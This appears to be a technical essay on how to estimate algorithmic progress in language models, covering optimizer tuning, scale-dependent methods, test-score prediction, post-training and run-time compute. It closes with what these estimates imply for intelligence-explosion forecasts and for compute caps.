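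Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, also found SGD competitive at very small batch sizes, even without momentum. But their results suggest that Srećković and colleagues had not given Adam its best settings at those sizes. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and with the usual setting of 0.95, half of that average comes from the last 13 or 14 updates. Those updates cover less text when batches are smaller, so Marek and colleagues recommend averaging over more of them, whereas Srećković and colleagues kept 0.95 throughout. The runs in which SGD beat Adam are therefore weaker evidence than the runs in which the two nearly tied.

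Even after tuning, SGD performs worse than Adam at large batch sizes. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tuned both optimizers and found about 8% higher loss with SGD when training a small GPT model on batches of 1,024 passages. With the amount of training data fixed, SGD did better at small batch sizes, but Adam overtook it as batches grew in language, vision, genomics and graph tasks. The batch size at which this happened depended on the data and the architecture.

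Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over SGD stays about the same at every model size. But they also found it nearly impossible to scale up an SGD-trained Transformer with a batch size above 128, so the first finding may not hold at the batch sizes a large cluster needs, where the advantage could be far bigger.

### Poor tuning can look like an effect of scale

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten optimizers, which their inventors often claimed could train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of the original comparisons had used GPT-3's settings for AdamW, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the best were only 1.1 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

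The gain seems to shrink as models grow. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay changed correctly with model size. With the wrong scaling rule, the gain quickly vanished. The studies are not directly comparable, because the 1.1× comes from models trained on eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, while Qiu and colleagues used compute-optimal runs. Still, a constant gain can appear to depend on scale if one method's settings get worse as models grow.

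The same could be true of the LSTM, whose measured disadvantage grows with compute. If its settings became less suitable at larger sizes, its curve would be too shallow and the extrapolated gap too large. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope, and they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate at eleven network widths, but each trial used only 5% of the compute-optimal amount of text. Wen and colleagues found that rankings of optimizers can reverse late in training, so the best learning rate in a short trial may not be the best for a full run.

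Some gains that grow with scale do not come from tuning. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) reports that most of the gain from one change to the Muon optimizer came from a poorly tuned baseline, but that the small remaining advantage grew with model size.

### Inventions that make large runs possible

Some inventions save little compute in a small model but prevent a large run from failing. For example, normalizing before each computation instead of after it leaves a direct path for the training signal through all the layers. In Gundlach and colleagues' small networks, this only saved some compute, but a deep network may fail to train without it.

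Initialization matters for a similar reason. If each layer makes the signal 10% larger, 12 layers multiply it by about 3 and 96 layers by about 9,400, so a careless initialization that goes unnoticed in a shallow network can ruin a deep one.

Other inventions work around hardware limits. Ordinary attention stores a score for every pair of tokens, which is about a million scores per head for a passage of 1,000 tokens and a billion for 32,000. FlashAttention processes the pairs in blocks and never stores all the scores at once. A scaled-up GPT-2 could be trained without FlashAttention, though more slowly, if its passages stayed at GPT-2's length of 1,024 tokens.

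To train an older system with GPT-4's compute, engineers would have to split the model itself across many processors. A Chinchilla-optimal model trained with that much compute would have about 400 billion parameters. Training with Adam typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the model would need 6.4 terabytes, or 80 processors with 80 gigabytes each, before storing any intermediate results.

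These inventions make the compute-equivalent gain hard to define. If researchers add them to the old system, the estimate excludes the inventions' contribution. If they don't, the old run fails, and no finite amount of compute would be enough to match the new result.

### Enough compute but not enough time

Hernandez and Brown counted operations partly because the number of operations usually limited their own experiments. In a very large run, time can limit an old method instead, because some of its steps have to wait for others.

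SGD has this problem because it needs small batches. Srećković and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter run took five days for 850,000 updates, or about half a second per 16,384-token update. A run with GPT-4's compute would require training on 8 trillion tokens, or about 490 million such updates. Even if engineers could keep each update of the much larger model to half a second, the run would last almost eight years. With batches of about 500,000 tokens, which Adam handled well, it would take three months.

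An LSTM has to process a passage one word at a time because a recurrent network computes its state at each word from that word and its previous state, as *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) describes. A Transformer processes all the words of a passage at once during training.

An LSTM can still process many separate passages side by side. With D tokens of text and B passages at a time, it has to work through D/B positions one after another, and then go back through them to calculate the updates. If each position takes time t in each direction, the run takes at least

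2 × (D/B) × t

By the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM that matched the Retro Transformer at the 2023 budget would train on about 7.5 trillion tokens. The table gives the minimum training time, however many processors are available:

| Passages processed at once | 0.1 milliseconds per position | 1 millisecond per position |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 136 days | 3.7 years |
| 1,024 | 17 days | 170 days |
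| 8,192 | 2 days | 21 days |

The times per position are guesses, since nobody has trained such an LSTM. Its roughly 380 billion parameters would have to be split across many processors that exchange results at every position, so 0.1 milliseconds is optimistic. With the batch size of 128 that Gundlach and colleagues used, the run could take years. Processing thousands of passages at once would shorten it to weeks, but nobody knows whether an LSTM of that size would learn well from such large batches. The compute estimate may therefore be for a run that nobody could have finished in a reasonable time.

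### Making the comparison fairer

Equal tuning is the obvious safeguard. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine aspects of AdamW training that a strong baseline should tune, including warmup, batch size and weight decay. It also recommends comparable tuning budgets for all optimizers. Equal budgets may not be enough for an old system, because a Transformer's default settings reflect years of other people's experiments. Wen and colleagues used a stricter procedure for their smaller models, changing one setting at a time for each optimizer until no further change helped.

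Tuning this thoroughly takes many training runs. Melis and colleagues' tuner took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM, and trying every combination of five values for six settings would take 15,625. Nobody can tune large models this way, so researchers need to tune at several smaller sizes and check how the best settings change with size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) repeats the learning-rate search at each size and reports the ratio of the highest best rate to the lowest. If that ratio is high for an old system, a rate chosen at one size probably won't suit a much larger one.

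*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) distinguishes between a method's best result after a comparable search for settings and its result with settings transferred by a published rule. Reporting both results for an old system would show how much of its deficit comes from settings that nobody had adapted to the new scale.

Researchers should also report failed runs. Srećković and colleagues sometimes had one successful run at a very high learning rate when the typical run failed, so they reported the highest stable rate. Reporting only the successful run would have made an unreliable method look dependable. If failures become more common as models grow, that is also a reason not to extend the curve much further.

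Because tuning quality is uncertain, the gain is better reported as a range than as a single number. In Gundlach and colleagues' fit, the LSTM's reducible loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.067. If better tuning lowered that loss by 5% at every scale, the LSTM would need about 2.1 times less compute to match a given result, and the estimated gain from replacing it with an early-style Transformer would fall from 1,300× to about 600×. A 10% reduction in loss would lower the gain to about 270×. Better tuning of the Transformer would raise the estimate.

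## From lower loss to abilities

Suppose researchers have decided how to handle the data and tuning, and estimate that a scaled-up GPT-2 would reach a loss of 2.0. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether the model could pass a law exam or fix a bug in a program. To compare the old system's abilities with a modern one's, the researchers have to convert the loss, or the compute itself, into test scores.

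### Predicting test scores

Researchers usually fit two curves, one that gives loss as a function of compute and one that gives the test score as a function of loss. The second curve holds only while the training text stays the same, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that all the tuning problems that affect predicted losses also affect predicted scores.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from compute:

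−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, a model that starts at Q = 0.25 rises to 0.50, then 0.71, then 0.84.

They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of larger models. The direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points on average. The two-step versions were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score. But the largest model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and every model used the same modern recipe.

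Changing the training text had a large effect. When Krajewski and colleagues trained the same design only on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, the models improved steadily on general questions but stayed near chance in mathematics and programming. An old system trained on old text could therefore show no progress on some modern tests even as its loss fell steadily.

Predictions for models that other people have released are less accurate. In 2024, the researcher David Owen extrapolated results from such models across a tenfold increase in compute and was off by about 6 percentage points on a combined score and 18 on individual tasks.

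The newest methods do better, but they need early results from the training run they forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve from its earlier results. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the first 80,000 steps of a training run to forecast scores at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. Both methods can help a developer whose run is under way, but they can't estimate how GPT-2 would have performed with GPT-4's compute, because no such run exists to provide the early results.

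### Measuring ability in an older family's compute

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method for answering almost exactly the counterfactual question. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests and found that models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others. A single number combining the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such numbers accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the first of these numbers rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

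To express a new model's ability in an older family's compute, they:

1. Combine the new model's scores into a single ability P for the task of interest.
2. Fit the line P = w·log C + b to the models of the older family, where C is their training compute.
3. Solve for the compute at which the line reaches the new model's ability, which gives log C = (P − b)/w.

If the older family is Meta's Llama 2, the result is the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would need to match the new model.

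Scores on simple tests predicted performance on harder tasks well. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the results of 30 stronger models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that take many steps by fitting only weaker models. Their preregistered predictions worked for models released over the next four months.

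However, they predicted GPT-4's results on hard tasks from GPT-4's own scores on easy ones. A scaled-up GPT-2 has no scores, so researchers would have to extend the straight line from step 2 far beyond the models used to fit it. The good results for GPT-4 don't test that extrapolation.

### Why small models reveal so little

Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. They stay near the level of guessing, climb steeply, then level off near the maximum. Ho and colleagues cite Owen's finding that scores are especially hard to forecast before the steep part begins.

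An invented example shows how bad this can get. Two recipes take a test with four answer choices, where guessing earns 25%:

| Training compute | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 25.8% | 25.5% |
| 10²² FLOP | 28.6% | 26.3% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 62.5% | 33.9% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 86.3% | 45.2% |

On a test with 1,000 questions, chance moves a score by about 1.4 points, so nobody could distinguish the two recipes at 10²¹ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, their scores are 41 points apart. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing because they were too noisy. The same cutoff would exclude every model here up to 10²² FLOP.

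Some sudden gains come from the way a test counts success. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. The underlying skill improves gradually while the score seems to jump. Ruan and colleagues found that, with enough models plotted, several abilities thought to appear suddenly followed smooth curves.

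Other tasks don't improve smoothly or predictably. Lourie and colleagues found this in 28 of their 46 tasks, where scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Details of the test also mattered. Scores on a set of common-sense questions went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another, which gave the models a different number of answer choices.

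### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, in August 2025. Epoch AI compared the two models' scores on the MMLU exam questions, treated their training compute as equal, and estimated progress of 2× to 5× a year.

The claim about compute is plausible. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million processor-hours for the larger gpt-oss model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller one. At 40% of the processors' peak speed, 210,000 hours would supply about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

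GPT-3 answered about 44% of MMLU questions correctly, and gpt-oss-20b answers 85.3% at its highest reasoning setting. To convert this gap into compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's earlier GPT models, leaving out reasoning models. The resulting estimate is 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between 37× and 4,300× over the 5.2 years between the releases.

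A simplified version of the conversion uses only two earlier models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An S-shaped curve that starts at 25% and passes through both models' scores reaches 85.3% at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 55 times GPT-3's compute, or a gain of 2.2× a year.

A trend drawn through successive GPT models, as in this calculation, probably understates how much compute the 2020 recipe would need, because the models differ in more than compute. OpenAI improved its data and methods in the almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the calculation treats those gains as if they came from compute. Suppose GPT-4's recipe was 20 times as efficient as GPT-3's, roughly what a gain of 3× a year would produce. GPT-3's recipe would then need nearly 1,000 times its original compute to match gpt-oss-20b, and the annual gain between those two models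 would be 3.8×.

GPT-3 is also an inefficient reference system, because OpenAI trained it on fewer than two tokens per parameter. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. If the counterfactual allows people using the old recipe to find this better split between model size and training data, the estimate of progress should be about 3× smaller.

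The choice of test favours the newer model. MMLU came out a few months after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have prepared GPT-3 for it. By the time OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, every developer reported MMLU scores, and its training text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. Better preparation for this kind of exam may explain part of the 2× to 5×, and training text written by larger models may explain another part.

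### Skills added after the main training run

The two models also differ in what OpenAI did after pre-training. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had no further training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the newer models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, and then a "high-compute" stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This taught them to reason step by step and to use tools such as a web browser.

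A fair comparison would give GPT-3 the same post-training as gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. Some indirect evidence suggests that post-training would matter less on MMLU than on other tests. Zhang and colleagues compared models that had only been pre-trained with the best post-trained models at the same compute. The pre-trained models scored close to the best on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but were far behind in mathematics and in following instructions. On a mathematics test, much more of the gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b would have come from post-training.

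In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on additions of this kind: tool use, better prompts, programs that guide a model through a task, methods of choosing among several answers, and training on newly generated data. Most of these improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review included no new experiments. Because different additions help with different tasks, one can't multiply the gains to get a total for a fully equipped old model.

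In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They calculated this compute-equivalent gain from an S-shaped curve through the scores of OpenAI's GPT models. The gain was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Other tests and other pairs of models gave results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×.

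Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was based on. Their curve also shares a weakness with the GPT-3 comparison. OpenAI's recipes improved from one GPT model to the next, so the curve overstates the effect of pre-training and understates the gain from reasoning. The gain also varied by subject. For one Claude model, it was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. They found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests they checked.

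*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that reasoning training can't really be expressed as a gain in efficiency. I think it can be on tests where pre-training alone keeps raising scores, because we can compare the compute used by a small model with reasoning training and a much larger one without it that gets the same score. On other tests, such as a long task that requires a browser, scores from pre-training alone level off below the new score, so there is no compute figure to report. Ho and Berg also point out a practical limit, since there isn't enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

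The benefit of post-training also depends on scale. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning would not have been worth doing on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important for models like GPT-4. If so, even if modern fine-tuning methods barely improve the original GPT-2, they might improve a GPT-2 trained with GPT-4's compute much more.

### More run-time compute for old weights

Researchers can also scale up an old model without further training by letting it compute for longer on each question. Anyone who has the stored weights can test this directly, as Fichte and colleagues did when they ran old SAT solvers on a new machine.

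One way is to let the model try repeatedly. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time, but if the chance is 0.01%, they will do so only 1% of the time. A typical benchmark mixes easy problems with extremely hard ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially as attempts increase, while the score on the whole benchmark improves much more slowly because the remaining failures are mostly on problems that the model almost never solves.

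Krajewski and colleagues measured this on programming problems and found that models trained with more compute also gained more from additional attempts. Run-time compute is therefore a poor substitute for training compute in a weak old model.

Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out a correct answer. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests and keep one that passes, but exam questions don't come with such a check. Random guessing on a four-choice MMLU question has a 94% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in ten tries, but without the answer key there is no way to tell which try was right. A model can instead give its most frequent answer. This helps when the correct answer is the most common one, but makes the model reliably wrong when a particular mistake is more common.

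Longer reasoning is the other way to use run-time compute. The model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries alternatives before it answers. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b's scores at three levels of reasoning effort, with the same weights and no tools beyond those a test itself requires:

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
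| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| Tau-Bench Airline, customer service | 32.0% | 42.6% | 38.0% |

Longer reasoning more than doubled the mathematics score but added only 5 points on MMLU. On the customer service tasks, the highest setting did worse than the middle one. Using the low setting in the comparison with GPT-3 would reduce the simplified estimate from 55× to about 30×, or from 2.2× to 1.9× a year, so run-time compute explains only a small part of the gap with GPT-3.

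Longer outputs explain much more of the gains from reasoning models. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. But even with extended thinking switched off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one, so part of the half attributed to training also came from longer outputs.

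The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in October 2025. He plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its outputs and used the trend to estimate how it would score if it wrote no more than the older model. He counted the improvement at equal length as the effect of training and the rest as the effect of longer outputs:

| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
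|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, school competition problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, harder competition problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The shares are approximate. Ord assumed, like Ho and Berg, that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added. The straight trend line also probably exaggerates the last share, since scores can't rise in a straight line all the way to 100%. But it still seems right that most of what looked like a tenfold gain in training efficiency came with much more computation for every answer.

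Claude 3.5 Sonnet might not have gained those points just by writing more, because reasoning training taught the newer model to make good use of outputs up to 30 times as long. An old model without this training may ramble, repeat itself or stop early when given a larger budget. Testing its stored weights with that budget would measure how much it gains without the training, and testing it again after fine-tuning would measure how much the training adds.

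Recent tests of this kind use recent models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 at its standard and highest run-time settings, with the same weights. The higher setting raised the model's position relative to the study's trend across models by 7.8 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published a similar test in 2026 on a model as old as GPT-2, although its weights are public and the experiment would be cheap.

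Programming problems with automatic checks would suit such a test best, because GPT-2 could make thousands of attempts and a program could pick out any that worked. GPT-2 could hardly do long reasoning, since it can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, while gpt-oss-20b uses more than 20,000 per problem on competition mathematics. The result would apply only to GPT-2 at its original size. A version trained with GPT-4's compute would probably gain more from each extra attempt, if the pattern Krajewski and colleagues found extends that far.

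## What the estimates imply for forecasts

Forecasters use estimates of past progress to predict how capable future AI systems will be. They multiply the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain from better methods to get the growth in effective compute, then extend that trend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives rates of 4.5× a year for compute and 3× a year for better methods. At those rates, effective compute grows 13.5× a year, or about 2,500× in three years.

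According to the same source, GPT-4 had 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2. At 13.5× a year, another increase of that size would take 4.4 to 5.3 years. If better methods contribute 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, it would take 3.0 to 3.6 years.

Estimates of software progress have affected well-known forecasts. As Epoch AI recounts, Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). The blogger Scott Alexander later argued that this date may be more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress.

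### If compute stops growing

Forecasters can multiply the rate of compute growth by the rate of improvement in methods as long as both trends continue. If compute growth slows, they also need to know how much of the gain from better methods depended on that growth.

Suppose that training compute has quadrupled every year and that the measured gain over an old reference system has doubled every year, so effective compute has grown 8× a year. Three forecasters explain this history differently:

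- The first thinks researchers find new methods every year that together double efficiency at any scale.
- The second thinks researchers found one method long ago, and its gain grows with the square root of compute. Quadrupling compute therefore doubles the gain.
- The third thinks each explanation accounts for half of the doublings.

All three explanations fit the past perfectly, but they lead to different forecasts of how much effective compute will grow over the next four years:

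| Explanation of past gains | Compute still grows 4× a year | Compute grows 2× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods that help at any scale | 4,096× | 256× | 16× |
| Half of each | 4,096× | 128× | 4× |
| One scale-dependent method | 4,096× | 64× | 1× |

Forethought makes a similar comparison with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400×, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155×, doubling about every 13 months. Over four years, the faster rate compounds to about 116× and the slower one to 13×.

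Even the slower rate may be too high for a forecast, because nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer. A forecaster who extends that rate assumes researchers will keep finding improvements that large. The rate also depends on the compute level used for the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20× in total, less than the 32× they attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips.

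### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

The question matters most for what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and use the better methods they find to build better AI researchers, all on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on how far this has gone. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people overseeing it only in broad terms, and 26% by August.

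Models of this feedback loop usually depend on a number called r, the returns to research effort. Doubling the total amount of research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If AI systems do all the research, and their output grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the previous one. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.75, each takes 26% longer and progress fades. The threshold is r = 1.

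Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data on three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives two reasons to revise earlier estimates of r, one upward and one downward. The upward revision arises because some of those estimates assumed that software improves 3× a year. If the true rate is nearer 10×, each unit of research effort achieved more than forecasters thought, so r is higher. Ho expects it to rise several-fold, but by the definition above, it would rise about 2.1× (the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of 3) if the growth in research effort stays the same.

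The other revision lowers r. In existing models, software progress comes from research effort, sometimes combined with the compute that researchers use for experiments. Ho knows of none that treats larger training runs as a separate source of progress. If much of the measured gain came from applying a few scale-dependent methods in increasingly large training runs, these models overstate what research achieved, and that part of the gain would disappear if compute were held fixed.

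Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers how large this effect might be. If algorithmic progress were half as fast with constant training compute, r would halve. Halving Chan and colleagues' reported range gives 0.6 to 0.95, entirely below the threshold. The essay generally argues that an explosion would overcome data shortages, but acknowledges that this compute bottleneck "could very plausibly block" one.

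If both revisions apply in full, they nearly cancel, but the halving is only a supposition. The comparison of 7 and 13 months gives it some support, but covers only pre-training loss, whereas Ho's figure of 10× a year includes post-training and better data. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, but did not rule it out. He gave even an extreme version, in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year, about a 15% chance.

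### Methods that suit fixed compute

Ho describes two ways that automated researchers might find improvements human researchers have missed. They might find a method that looks poor in small experiments but scales so well that it gives a large gain at existing budgets, or they might find a great many improvements that work at any scale. He suspects both are hard, because otherwise people would probably have found such improvements already, but he can't rule out that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would succeed.

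Better data is another possible route, since its benefits may not depend on larger training runs. Patel and Han found large gains from newer text at small, fixed budgets. But Forethought expects this route to become harder. Developers have improved their data largely by filtering human writing and paying human experts for demonstrations. Once AI systems surpass those experts, the systems will have to create better examples themselves. Forethought expects this to slow every step, perhaps by 50%, but thinks each step could still be faster than the one before.

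Forethought, in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, also suggests that scale-dependence might make an explosion more likely. It divides possible improvements into pools, each accessible only above a certain level of compute. Progress at fixed compute was slow in the past, but a pool that opens at much larger scales might contain far more improvements. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, many methods might be available that researchers could not have found at 10²⁷. This is possible, but there is no evidence yet about what those pools contain, so the argument mainly weakens confidence in any extrapolation from the past.

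### Finding improvements with small experiments

Even if training runs stay the same size, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Josephson argues that the most valuable improvements need large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which makes a software-only explosion harder. He reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments and notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments are frontier-scale. Josephson replies that leading developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 processors, far more than independent researchers can afford.

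A commenter on Josephson's post answered that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose experiments used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier training run at the time. The commenter argued that if careful small experiments can predict that an improvement will help more at large scale, it doesn't matter that the benefit depends on scale. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute supports this view. But predicting how one training method will scale is easier than choosing among hundreds of unproven ones, many of which look good only in small tests.

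Economic estimates also depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI developers can substitute research labour for compute. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so many more AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. When they assumed that experiments do have to grow, the two became strong complements, and extra researchers achieved little without more compute. The data on research spending are limited, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

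Some models leave out the compute needed for experiments, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which studies AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips. The paper also uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research those chips can supply, rather than training compute adjusted for better methods. Forecasters should not combine numbers based on the two definitions.

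### How more compute would have changed research

Researchers adapt their work to which resources are scarce and which are plentiful, a response economists call induced innovation. An estimate made by scaling up GPT-2's recipe unchanged omits this response, so it doesn't show how the field would have developed if GPT-4's compute had been available in 2019.

More compute would have allowed more experiments, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. A commenter on Josephson's post assumed that the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of compute when the number of human researchers is fixed. By that rule, ten times as much compute would make algorithmic progress about three times as fast. The commenter was guessing about modest changes to present-day budgets, so the rule may not hold for a tenfold increase in 2019.

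Researchers with larger budgets also face different problems. They have little reason to work on splitting a model across thousands of processors until they have that many processors and a model that needs them. If researchers in 2019 had had the clusters of 2023, they would have encountered such problems sooner and probably solved some of them sooner.

Abundant compute could also have delayed other ideas. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and relied on methods that save memory and computation, such as compressing the data that attention stores and doing arithmetic with fewer digits. With plenty of chips, its researchers might have put less effort into these savings. So more compute in the past would probably have led to large-scale methods sooner, but it could have raised or lowered efficiency overall.

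### The compute behind past innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100 provides about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

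| Innovation | Operations in the experiments | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 23 TFLOP/s |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 TFLOP/s |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 149 TFLOP/s |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 TFLOP/s |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many processors | Negligible | 50,000 TFLOP/s |

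Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Some of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model, though they might still need many processors to test it at scale. Among the other 27, the operations used grew 2.5× a year. Hardware speed grew 2.1× a year across the innovations. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the increase.

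Barnett then examined which innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute or hardware. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have allowed about half of them. The hardware cap would have allowed FlashAttention, for example, but not ZeRO. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress.

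The estimates leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at closed companies, and later studies confirming that a method works at scale. Researchers under a cap might therefore have found fewer than half of the innovations. But they could also have used their compute more carefully, run their hardware for longer, or looked for different methods. The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer, whose inventors used a single machine with eight graphics processors, was worth far more than the other innovations they studied.

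### Limits on compute and chip exports

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight. He also expects US export controls to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware for the necessary experiments.

Sanderson and colleagues take an intermediate position. They argue that hardware controls would slow progress by making compute-dependent methods harder to test and refine. They think progress would still continue, because other improvements help even small models. However, the combined gain in their experiments was already smaller in the larger of their two small models. The improvements they tested also already exist, so the results give little evidence about how many similar ones are left for researchers under a compute limit to find.

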